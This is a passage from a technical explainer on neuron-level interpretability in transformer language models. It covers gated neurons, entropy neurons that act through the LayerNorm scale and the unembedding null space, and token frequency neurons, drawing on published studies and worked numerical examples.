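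So the neurons carry partly different information about the next token, as the ensemble explanation requires. But the classifiers learned their own weights for combining the activations, whereas the model combines them through its fixed output weights. The experiment shows that a useful ensemble could be built from these neurons, but not whether the model uses them as one. Ablating the neurons for one kind of token, first one at a time and then in larger and larger groups, would be more informative, particularly if the errors on those tokens increased with the size of the group.

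### Gated neurons

The neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia each have one vector of input weights. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and many other newer models use gated neurons, which have two. In the SwiGLU variant, the activation is

n = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalised residual stream. Swish resembles GeLU, so the first factor is never far below zero. The second factor can be large with either sign, however, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation and subtract its output weights from the residual stream.

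This undermines the skew test. If we reverse the signs of both w_in and w, the two changes cancel and the neuron behaves as before, but the skew of W_U w changes sign. So positive skew alone isn't enough to identify a prediction neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, estimated the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine between w_gate and w_in, though they don't consider this estimate very reliable. The problem also affects the counts by Lad and colleagues for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which use gated neurons. Their evidence that suppression dominates in the final layers is stronger for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi.

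Gerstner and Schütze's main contribution is to compare a neuron's input weights with its output weights. They sort neurons into six classes by the cosines between the output weights and the two sets of input weights, and treat a cosine beyond ±0.5 as a match. The table gives their counts for OLMo-7B, combining typical and atypical members of each class. The last column counts prediction and suppression neurons together because their signs are uncertain.

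| Class | What the neuron does when its gate is open | All neurons | Prediction or suppression neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Strengthens the direction that both sets of input weights detect | 260 | 21 |
| Conditional enrichment | Strengthens one direction if the gate detects another | 122,347 | 62 |
| Depletion | Weakens the direction that both sets of input weights detect | 847 | 187 |
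| Conditional depletion | Weakens one direction if the gate detects another | 12,483 | 88 |
| Proportional change | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the other input | 23,942 | 342 |
| Orthogonal output | Writes a direction that neither set of input weights detects | 192,377 | 1,029 |

Suppression neurons lower the logits of certain tokens, whether or not the model was about to predict them. They differ from depletion neurons, which weaken something already in the residual stream that need not correspond to any token. Most prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B write a direction that they don't read. Still, 22% of the depletion neurons are prediction or suppression neurons, compared with 0.5% of all neurons. Depletion neurons are concentrated in the last layers, as are prediction and suppression neurons, which may account for much of the overlap.

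Across 12 models with gated neurons, conditional enrichment was the most common input-output interaction in the early-middle layers, while the last few layers tended towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons carry out the residual sharpening that Lad and colleagues describe, but they had not yet tested this by ablation. In GPT-2, neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the early layers, so findings about older models may not apply to models with gated neurons.

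In their six case studies, each neuron has a clear group of output tokens, but the input weights show that the neurons act on these groups in different circumstances. Neuron 28.9766 promotes "well" when both sets of input weights indicate that "well" is already a likely prediction. Its strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens was on "Oh", where the text continued with "well". Neuron 30.10972 promotes "when" through a negative activation, if the residual stream points towards time-related words but away from "when" itself. Someone who looked only at its output weights could easily get the direction of its effect wrong.

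Neuron 31.9634 is a depletion neuron for "again". Its strong positive activations lower the logit of "again", often where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". But where "again" is a plausible continuation and only weakly present in the residual stream, Swish gives a small negative value, so the activation becomes negative and the neuron promotes "again". Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret, mostly those with the highest kurtosis in each class, so typical neurons are probably harder to interpret.

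### From a token list to an effect

The number of neurons classed as prediction or suppression neurons depends heavily on the threshold. Gerstner and Schütze required an excess kurtosis of about 231, which left 1,729 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons. Lad and colleagues, whose criteria followed those of Gurnee and colleagues, classed nearly 15% of neurons per layer as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons in the best Phi models. They found several times fewer in GPT-2 and Pythia. Comparisons between models mean little unless they use the same threshold.

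The projection also leaves out the LayerNorm scale, so it doesn't give the actual change in a logit. If a token's entry in W_U w is 0.5 and the activation rises by 2, the logit rises by 0.5 when the scale is 2 and by 0.1 when the scale is 10. For the same reason, an entropy neuron appears to have almost no effect in this projection.

A clear list of tokens doesn't prove that a neuron affects them in practice. The neuron may hardly ever activate, or other neurons may cancel its effect. The list can also mislead, because in GPT-2 Large a few odd tokens rank near the top for many unrelated neurons. To confirm the effect, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and check that the model's predictions for the listed tokens change more than those for other tokens.

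Neuron 31.892 in GPT-2 Large passes this kind of test for a single token, " an" with its leading space. The model gives " an" a 64% probability of coming next after a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree and then climbing an apple tree. If the prompt has a lemon tree instead of the apple tree, " a" is more likely than " an". Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restored 50% of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the output of the neuron's whole MLP layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no net effect.

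The neuron's output weights fit this result, since their dot product with " an" is far larger than with most other tokens. Its behaviour on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text fits too. The more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the patching result comes from a single pair of prompts, and other neurons also promote " an". The activity of a neuron in layer 28 that promotes " though" is much less closely related to the model's predictions of that word, partly because the neuron also promotes " however".

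## Finding entropy neurons and testing how they work

Kurtosis and skewness identify neurons that strongly affect particular tokens, but they miss entropy neurons, whose projection W_U w is close to zero for every token. Researchers can find entropy neurons by looking for output weight vectors that have a large norm but little direct effect on the logits, and then testing whether the neuron acts through the LayerNorm scale.

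### Long output weights with little effect on the logits

Gurnee and colleagues found their first entropy neuron by looking at the neurons with the largest weight norms. Weight decay shrinks every GPT-2 weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinkage. They therefore expected neurons with large norms to be important. Most were fairly uninteresting neurons that activate on the BOS token. But in one GPT-2 Medium model, neuron 23.945 had the 15th-largest norm and the lowest variance in W_U w of any neuron.

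This was odd because neuron 23.945 is in the final layer, where it can affect only the output. It seemed to have almost no effect on the output, yet training had kept its weights large. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that it acts through the LayerNorm scale.

Stolfo and colleagues use a normalised version of this variance, which they call LogitVar:

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖) ]

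Here u_t is token t's row of W_U, so each term is the cosine similarity described earlier, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. If LogitVar is very low, the neuron moves all logits by nearly the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities. For comparison, randomly chosen directions in GPT-2 Small have an average LogitVar of at most 1/768, or about 0.0013, and an entropy neuron should score far below that.

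LogitVar does not measure a neuron's norm, so Stolfo and colleagues plotted both for the final-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small. They selected six neurons for closer study from a small group with a substantial norm and an unusually low LogitVar.

### The effective null space

Long output weights can have a flat projection only if W_U nearly ignores their direction. To find the directions it ignores, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding:

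W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The diagonal of Σ holds the matching singular values, from largest to smallest. If a neuron writes a unit vector along the direction v_i, the logits change by a vector of length σ_i (before the division by the LayerNorm scale). GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the square root of that is about 224, so each logit typically changes by about σ_i/224.

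In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around index 755 of 768. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on any logit, and these form the effective null space. Stolfo and colleagues found this striking because the unembedding has to distinguish 50,257 tokens using only 768 directions, yet training leaves about 1.6% of those directions practically unused. Earlier work had linked the directions with the smallest singular values to heads' attention to the first token.

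One unused direction, the vector with the same value in every entry, is trivial because LayerNorm removes it by subtracting the mean of the residual stream before the unembedding. It doesn't change the LayerNorm scale either, so a neuron could not change the entropy through it.

Stolfo and colleagues then measured how much of each neuron's output goes into the null space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

where V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values. A neuron with ρ = 1 writes only into the null space, and a neuron with ρ = 0 doesn't write into it at all. The six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small wrote almost exclusively into it.

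The two scores are closely related. The total effect of a vector w on the logits, before the division by the scale, is

‖W_U w‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · w)²

LogitVar is roughly this sum divided by the squared norm of w, apart from the adjustment for the length of each token's row. It weights each direction by its squared singular value, while ρ treats a direction as either inside or outside the null space. The two measures can give different results when a neuron writes into directions with small singular values that fall just outside the bottom k.

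The choice of k therefore matters, and researchers have chosen it differently. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 directions for GPT-2 Small and about 1% of directions for the other models. Tighidet and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in each model's singular values, which gave them larger null spaces. They used 40 directions for GPT-2 Small, so a neuron that wrote only into the additional 28 would have ρ = 1 under their definition but ρ = 0 under Stolfo and colleagues' definition.

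The last column of the table gives the ρ expected for a random direction, which is about √(k/d) for a residual stream with d entries.

| Model | Study | Entries in the residual stream (d) | Directions in the null space (k) | ρ of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Stolfo and colleagues | 768 | 12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 Small | Tighidet and colleagues | 768 | 40 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Stolfo and colleagues | 4,096 | 40 | 0.10 |
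| Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B | Tighidet and colleagues | 4,096 | 96 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5 | Tighidet and colleagues | 2,048 | 48 | 0.15 |

A neuron with a high ρ can also have a large component outside the null space, because ρ is a ratio of lengths and lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If ρ = 0.9, the component outside the null space is √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, of the neuron's norm. If the norm is 10, that component has a length of about 4.4, which could be more than the length of an ordinary neuron's entire output weight vector. Such a neuron could have a considerable direct effect on particular tokens.

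### How writing into the null space raises entropy

In the toy vocabulary with logits 4, 2 and 0, doubling the LayerNorm scale raised entropy from 0.44 to 0.83. Suppose the scale starts at 1 and a neuron writes a vector into the null space that is perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream. The scale then becomes

s = √(1 + c²)

where c is the length of the neuron's contribution relative to the rest of the stream. With c = √3, or about 1.7, the scale doubles.

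Doubling the scale takes a very large contribution. With c = 0.5, the scale rises by 12% and entropy only reaches 0.51. With c = 0.1, the scale rises by 0.5%. The effect grows with the square of the contribution, so a neuron with short output weights and ordinary activations would hardly change the scale by itself.

This changes if other components have already written to the null space. Suppose they have written a vector as long as the rest of the stream, so that the scale is √2. If the neuron adds 0.1 in the same direction, the scale rises by 5% instead of 0.5%. If it adds 0.1 in the opposite direction, the scale falls by nearly 5%. The size and direction of the neuron's effect therefore depend on what other components have written.

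When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of neuron 23.945 at higher values, the LayerNorm scale increased greatly and entropy rose, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The loss rose if the model had initially been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

The stable ranking is better evidence than the increase in scale, which is expected from a neuron with such long output weights. A neuron with equally long weights that favoured particular tokens would also have increased the scale, but it would have moved those tokens up the ranking.

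In the same model, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 22.2882 forms an antipodal pair with 23.945, meaning that their output weights point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising the activation of 22.2882 lowered both the LayerNorm scale and the average entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. They found an even clearer pair in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models may have one or more general directions for uncertainty, along which some neurons push one way and some the other.

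A neuron can only lower the scale by cancelling something that is already in the stream. Suppose 23.945 and other components have together written a vector of length 10 in the direction of 23.945's output weights, and 22.2882 adds a vector of length b. The combined length is

√(100 + b² − 2 × 0.886 × 10b)

This falls from 10 to a minimum of 4.6 when b is 8.9. It then rises, returning to 10 when b is 17.7 and reaching 16.8 when b is 25. An anti-entropy neuron can therefore raise entropy if its activation is high enough. Similarly, an entropy neuron can lower entropy on tokens where the stream already points strongly the other way. Cancellation could explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall as the activation rose, though they did not test this.

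Unlike 23.945, neuron 22.2882 is one layer before the last, so some of its effect on entropy may come from how the attention heads and neurons in layer 23 respond to it. A researcher could test this by fixing the activation of 22.2882 while keeping the outputs of layer 23 at their original values. If entropy fell by the same amount as when layer 23 can respond, the effect would come directly from the scale.

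### Freezing the LayerNorm scale

The fixed-activation experiment shows that entropy neurons can change the scale and entropy together, but it doesn't measure how much of a neuron's ordinary effect comes from the scale. Stolfo and colleagues measured this by comparing total and direct effects under mean ablation. For the total effect, they recomputed the LayerNorm scale s′ from the ablated residual stream x′, and for the direct effect they kept the scale s of the original run:

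TE = average of | loss(x, s) − loss(x′, s′) |

DE = average of | loss(x, s) − loss(x′, s) |

They then computed

1 − DE/TE

which is near 1 if the effect almost disappears when the scale can't change, and near 0 if freezing the scale makes no difference.

The following table shows the test applied to three invented neurons on a single token. In each case the original logits are 2, 1 and 0, the scale is 2, the top token is correct and the loss is 0.408.

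| Invented neuron | Loss after ablation | Loss after ablation with the scale frozen | TE | DE | 1 − DE/TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only into the null space and doubles the scale | 0.143 | 0.408 | 0.265 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubles the scale and slightly favours the correct token | 0.172 | 0.442 | 0.236 | 0.035 | 0.85 |
| Favours the correct token and doesn't change the scale | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0 |

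Without the first neuron, the scale returns to 1 and the logits return to 4, 2 and 0. When the scale is frozen at 2, ablating the neuron changes nothing, because it doesn't contribute to the numerators. The second neuron adds 0.2 to the numerator of the correct token's logit, which lowers the ratio to 0.85. The third is an ordinary prediction neuron, so ablating it has the same effect whether or not the scale can change.

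When Stolfo and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of the total.

The result of comparing six hand-picked neurons with a random sample could depend on which six were chosen, so Stolfo and colleagues also plotted ρ against 1 − DE/TE for every neuron in the layer. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the effects that depended most on the scale. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism because ρ comes from the weights alone, while the ratio comes from running the model.

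They preferred this ratio to the size of the indirect effect, the part of the change that passes through the scale. A neuron with very long output weights that strongly promotes one token also has a large indirect effect, because the length of those weights changes the scale. The ratio is correctly low for such a neuron, because most of its effect remains when the scale is frozen.

The ratio can be high even for a neuron that does almost nothing. For example, if the total effect is 0.0001 and the direct effect is 0.00002, the ratio is 0.8, so researchers should also report the total effect. The ratio can be negative when a neuron's routes oppose each other. In the earlier example, with a total effect of 0.1 and a direct effect of 0.3, it is −2. Values between 0 and 1 may also hide some cancellation, so "80% of the effect runs through LayerNorm" is shorthand rather than an exact decomposition.

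Researchers often estimate a component's effect on the logits by multiplying its output by W_U and dividing by the LayerNorm scale from the original run. This misses any effect the component has by changing the scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error of this estimate for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They removed each head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale, and compared the actual change in the correct token's logit with the estimate. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

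So attention heads also affect the output through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues found little sign that ordinary neurons do this, probably because a single neuron usually writes a much shorter vector than a head. Entropy neurons are unusual because so much of their effect goes through the scale.

### Removing LayerNorm from the model

Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism by building versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm's variable scale. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and continued training between replacements. The procedure took 500 training steps for GPT-2 Medium. The resulting model had a loss of 2.764 on web text, compared with 2.739 for a control model that had the same additional training but kept LayerNorm.

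Baroni and colleagues then looked for final-layer neurons with a large norm and a nearly uniform effect on all logits. The same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original model, the control model and the model without LayerNorm. These neuron numbers differ from Gurnee and colleagues' 945 because that study used a replication of GPT-2 with different weights. Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. This raised the original model's loss for all three neurons, most for 3144, but had no effect on the loss of the model without LayerNorm.

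Part of this result follows from the formula. With a fixed scale, a final-layer neuron can affect the prediction only through W_U w, and Baroni and colleagues had selected neurons for which W_U w is almost uniform. The experiment also shows that these neurons didn't gain another use during 500 steps of training, which could, for example, have turned their output weights towards useful tokens.

The neurons' effects were also much weaker in the control model than in the original, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to their training settings. The additional training alone therefore accounts for some of the decline, so the fair comparison is between the control model, where a weakened effect remained, and the model without LayerNorm, where it was gone.

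The model without LayerNorm was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. We would expect confidence to rise if entropy neurons had stopped working, but removing LayerNorm also changes the input to every block. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for the entropy neurons to be the only cause. Restoring the variable scale in the final LayerNorm alone, without further training, would help separate the two explanations.

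### Differences between model families

Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. In every model, some final-layer neurons wrote mainly into the effective null space. By the ratio above, the LayerNorm scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

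With a ratio of 0.35, an ablation that changes the loss by 0.10 on average still changes it by 0.065 when the scale is frozen, so more than half of the effect comes from changes to particular logits. A neuron with a high ρ in Pythia or Gemma may therefore not work like the ones in GPT-2 Small. It may both spread the distribution and favour certain tokens.

The results for LLaMA 2 7B show that the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of LayerNorm. The model's RMSNorm divides by

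s = √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε)

A vector in the null space also increases the scale that RMSNorm divides by, so the frozen-scale test works without changes. RMSNorm has no learned offset, so in LLaMA 2 a vector written entirely into a true null space would leave the ranking of tokens unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues ablated each final-layer neuron of LLaMA 2 7B on 4,000 tokens and measured how much the entropy changed and how often the model's top prediction changed. Ablating the neurons whose effects depended on the normalization scale changed entropy a lot but rarely changed the top prediction.

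It is still unclear why the families differ. Stolfo and colleagues suspect differences in architecture and training settings, and they examined one possible cause, dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, so a model can't rely on any single value, which encourages redundant storage of information. They reasoned that this redundancy would make the rows of the unembedding more linearly dependent, which would leave some directions with almost no effect on the logits.

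To test this, they compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The singular values of the unembedding were generally lower in the version with dropout. The gap was wider for the smallest ten or so, which suggests that the dropout version has a more pronounced null space.

The comparison covers one pair of small models and examines the unembedding, not the neurons. Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they didn't count these neurons or run the frozen-scale test in either model. They also note that entropy neurons could exist without dropout. A direct test would compare the number of neurons with a high ρ and their values of 1 − DE/TE across several pairs of models.

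### Disagreement over which neurons to select

Output weights with a large norm led researchers to entropy neurons in GPT-2, but norm doesn't seem to be a reliable criterion for newer models. In Llama-3-8B, neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ have output weights with a relatively small norm, so Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by LogitVar and ρ alone. They selected 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 6 to 14 in each of the other models, never more than 0.2% of the final layer.

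In Llama-3-8B, which has gated neurons, the output norm by itself doesn't measure how much a neuron writes. A gated neuron's activation is proportional to w_in, so multiplying w_in by 10 and dividing the output weights w by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged but makes its output norm ten times smaller. GPT-2's GeLU neurons can't be rescaled exactly this way, because changing the size of the input weights also changes the shape of the response. For them, the output norm is a somewhat better guide, though the activation still matters.

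The argument from weight decay also has to change, because weight decay penalises the squared lengths of w_in and w separately, so a short w can go with a long w_in. The neuron's effect on the LayerNorm scale depends on the length of its actual contribution, |n| ‖w‖, compared with the length of the residual stream. A researcher can measure both lengths by running the model on ordinary text.

The short output weights in Llama-3-8B have three possible interpretations. The neurons may have large activations that make up for their short weights. Their contributions may be small but still matter because other components have already put a long vector in the null space. Or the neurons may not work through the scale, and resemble GPT-2's entropy neurons only in the direction of their weights. Ablating them changed some of the model's answers when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned.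 But Tighidet and colleagues don't report a frozen-scale test, so their results don't show which interpretation is right.

Other recent studies have used different rules to select entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, keeps the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest norms and then takes the ten with the lowest LogitVar. In Llama-3-8B, this rule would probably exclude many of the neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, use only LogitVar.

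| Study | Criteria | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Large norm and lowest variance in W_U w | One in GPT-2 Medium, plus its opposite |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Large norm and low LogitVar, later ρ | Six in GPT-2 Small |
| Baroni and colleagues | Large norm and nearly uniform effect on the logits | Three in GPT-2 Medium |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | Top quarter by norm, then lowest LogitVar | Ten per model |
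| Tighidet and colleagues | Low LogitVar and high ρ | About 6 to 14 per model |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | Lowest LogitVar | 15 or 30 per model, depending on the experiment |

These rules can select different neurons in the same model, so two studies of "entropy neurons" may not be about the same kind of neuron. A rule that always takes a fixed number of neurons can also take too many. If only five neurons in a model write mainly into the null space, a rule that takes 30 will include 25 that don't.

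LogitVar alone is also limited because it doesn't measure how much a neuron writes. Suppose two neurons with the same LogitVar write into the null space with an activation of 3, and the rest of the residual stream has a length of 100. If the first neuron has an output norm of 10, its contribution has a length of 30 and raises the scale by 4.4%. If the second has a norm of 1, it raises the scale by less than 0.05%, so only the first noticeably affects entropy.

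The neurons that Kuleshova and colleagues selected did affect entropy as a group. They set the activations of the 30 final-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar to their means while three open models answered questions about a passage. Entropy fell consistently, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. This fits the idea that the selected neurons normally raise entropy, but it doesn't show how they do so. Ablating them could produce the same fall if each neuron normally made unlikely tokens slightly more likely without using the LayerNorm scale.

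Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by using the weights only to shortlist neurons. Calculating LogitVar and ρ for every final-layer neuron takes little computation, and running the model on some text gives the typical length of each neuron's contribution. The frozen-scale test then shows which shortlisted neurons depend on the scale. For gated neurons, the shortlist should include those with short output weights.

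No published frozen-scale test seems to cover a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model Stolfo and colleagues tested was Gemma 2B, from 2024, one of the models in which the scale explained only 30 to 40% of the effect. It is still unknown whether today's larger models have entropy neurons that work mainly through the scale, as GPT-2 Small and LLaMA 2 7B do.

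## Finding neurons that act through token frequency

The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small spread or sharpen a prediction without favouring particular tokens. A neuron could also change a model's confidence by favouring common tokens over rare ones, or the reverse. When the context gives few clues, a reasonable prediction is the unigram distribution, which is how often each token appears in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that models regulate their confidence partly by moving their output towards or away from this distribution. They looked for neurons that do this in the final layer of Pythia 410M, because its training text, the Pile, was publicly available.

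### Computing the frequency direction

The researcher first counts how often each vocabulary token occurs in the training text. If q_t is token t's share of all the tokens, its entry in the frequency direction is

f_t = log q_t − (mean of log q over the vocabulary)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these frequencies are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Subtracting their mean, −1.42, from each gives the frequency direction, (1.07, −0.19, −0.88).

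The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher must leave out any token that never occurs in the text or assign it a small count. This choice can matter because rare tokens have as much weight as common ones in the mean and in the calculations below. Assigning an unseen token a count of 1 instead of 0.1 raises its log frequency by 2.3.

A neuron can write along this direction only if the unembedding W_U allows it. In GPT-2 Small, the direction has 50,257 entries, but a neuron writes a vector with only 768, which W_U maps to a pattern across the vocabulary. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found that W_U can produce a pattern very close to token frequency. They averaged each token's predicted probability over 8,192 text samples, then fitted the logarithm of this average as a linear function of the token's row in W_U.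 The fit explained about 89% of the variance in GPT-2, 86% in Pythia 2.8B and 88% in GPT-J, compared with almost none for random targets.

The derivation also shows which direction in the residual stream produces this pattern. Apart from a term that is the same for every token, token t's log probability is u_t · h, where u_t is the token's row of W_U and h is the final vector after LayerNorm. Averaged over many texts, this becomes u_t · h̄, where h̄ is the average of h. If the logarithm of the average probability is close to the average of the log probabilities, h̄ is the direction that encodes each token's overall probability. A neuron that writes along h̄ therefore pushes the model towards its average prediction, and one that writes in the opposite direction pushes it away.

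Cho and colleagues tested this by editing the rows of ten random tokens along the fitted direction, aiming to multiply or divide each token's average probability by up to 20. In GPT-2, the resulting probability typically missed the target by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 3 without any edit.

### Measuring the distance from the unigram distribution

To measure how far a prediction p is from the unigram distribution q, Stolfo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

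KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_t log(q_t / p_t)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Otherwise, it is the average extra loss from using p instead of q to predict tokens drawn from q. Common tokens count most because q_t multiplies each term.

On 10,000 tokens of text, Pythia 410M's output tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when its entropy was higher. This fits the idea that the model falls back on token frequency when it is uncertain, but we would expect some correlation even if it didn't. A confident prediction leaves little probability for other tokens, including common ones, which makes the divergence large. With the three frequencies above, an output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 0.59, even though it favours the most common token. An even output has a divergence of only 0.30.

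For the same reason, an entropy neuron can change the divergence considerably without acting on token frequency. Finding token frequency neurons therefore requires testing whether the change is along the frequency direction.

### Undoing the change along the frequency direction

The test resembles the frozen-scale test for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablate a final-layer neuron and compute the new logits ℓ′, letting the LayerNorm scale change as usual. They then give the logits back their original component along the frequency direction:

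ℓ* = ℓ′ + [(ℓ · f − ℓ′ · f) / ‖f‖²] f

where ℓ stands for the original logits. If we write δ = ℓ′ − ℓ for the change that the ablation causes, the formula becomes

ℓ* = ℓ + δ − (δ · f / ‖f‖²) f

The last term removes the part of δ that runs along f, so only the part at right angles to f remains. The total effect, TE, is the same as in the frozen-scale test. The direct effect uses the corrected logits:

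DE_freq = average of | loss(ℓ) − loss(ℓ*) |

The frequency-mediated share is 1 − DE_freq/TE.

In the three-token vocabulary, suppose ablating a neuron adds half the frequency direction to the logits. The correction removes the entire change, so the share is 1. If the ablation instead adds 0.5 to only the middle token's logit, the corrected logits still differ from the originals by 0.05, 0.49 and −0.04. Most of the neuron's effect remains, so the share is low.

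In a real vocabulary, the test mainly detects neurons that shift the logits of all tokens according to their frequency. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the entries of f have a typical size of 2.5, and a neuron adds 1 to the logits of the 20 most common tokens, whose entries in f are all 8. Then δ · f is 160 and ‖f‖² is 312,500, so the correction changes the logits of those 20 tokens by only 0.004. This is an ordinary prediction neuron for words such as "the" and "of". It favours common words, but its frequency-mediated share is close to zero.

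An entropy neuron can cause the opposite error. It multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor, so if common tokens already have higher logits, part of the change is along f. If the logits are exactly proportional to f, the whole change is along f and the neuron's share is 1. A researcher can rule this out by freezing the LayerNorm scale while measuring both the total and the direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues instead mark the strongest entropy neurons separately in their plots, which shows where they fall but doesn't remove the overlap between the two routes.

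For each neuron in Pythia 410M's final layer, the researchers compared the share of its effect mediated by token frequency with the average absolute change in KL divergence after ablation. Some neurons had high values for both, and ablating them changed the divergence about as much as ablating some entropy neurons. For five of these token frequency neurons, the effect on the loss was much smaller after the correction, partly because the researchers had used the same measure to pick them.

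### How favouring rare tokens can lower confidence

A push towards rare tokens can bring the output closer to the unigram distribution if the model already gives frequency too much weight. Suppose the model gives each token a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.5. Three tokens with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then have probabilities of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04. Subtracting half the frequency direction from the logits favours the rarer tokens and lowers the exponent to 1, so the output equals the unigram distribution and has higher entropy.

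The next table shows what the same push does to two other outputs.

| Output before | Output after | Entropy | KL divergence from the unigram distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Rises from 0.56 to 0.80 | Falls from 0.05 to 0 |
| 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Rises from 1.02 to 1.10 | Rises from 0.07 to 0.30 |
| 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.04, 0.90 | Falls from 0.61 to 0.40 | Rises from 1.15 to 1.78 |

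In the middle row, the model already underweighted token frequency, so the push moves the output further from the unigram distribution even though entropy rises. In the last row, the model already gave the rarest token a fairly high probability, so the push raises the model's confidence. We therefore can't tell whether the neuron raises or lowers confidence from its weights alone.

### Neuron 23.417 on ordinary text

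Stolfo and colleagues most closely studied neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, which behaves as in the first row. Its output weights project negatively onto the frequency direction, so a higher activation suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it also brings the output closer to the unigram distribution and raises the output's entropy.

On tokens where the model's top prediction was right, ablating the neuron generally lowered the loss, so the neuron had been slightly reducing the probability of the correct token. We would expect this if the neuron makes the model more cautious. To find out whether the caution helps overall, we would also need the change in loss on ordinary text where the top prediction was wrong.

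Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is on average biased towards common tokens, beyond what their frequency justifies. But the sign of one neuron's weights is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would compare the model's average prediction over a large amount of text with the unigram distribution of that text. The two match if the model's probabilities are accurate. The tokens in their plot may also be unrepresentative, since common tokens are often easier to predict, and a model that correctly expects a common token will give it far more probability than its overall frequency.

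Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, report a related bias in the much larger Pythia 12B. They counted how often each token was the model's top prediction on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and compared this with the token's frequency in the corpus. On a log-log plot the slope was 1.35, so a token ten times as common as another was the top prediction about 22 times as often. This doesn't show that the model's probabilities are biased. If "the" has a 60% chance of coming next in some context, an accurate model will make it the top prediction every time, though it comes next only 60% of the time.

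Pythia's last layers may also make the model less confident. Lad and colleagues found that the entropy of the intermediate predictions sometimes rises there, and they suggest that these layers reduce overconfidence. Neuron 23.417 could contribute to this rise, but so could entropy neurons and suppression neurons.

### Neuron 23.417 on repeated text

The neuron's effect on entropy reverses when the text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 sequences of 100 tokens, repeated each one, and recorded the activations of six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. Four of them (417, 3412, 2017 and 87) became much more active during the repetition. Clipped mean ablation of 417, 3412 or 87 then raised the entropy significantly more than ablation of ten random neurons did, so the high activation of these three neurons makes the model more confident on repeated text.

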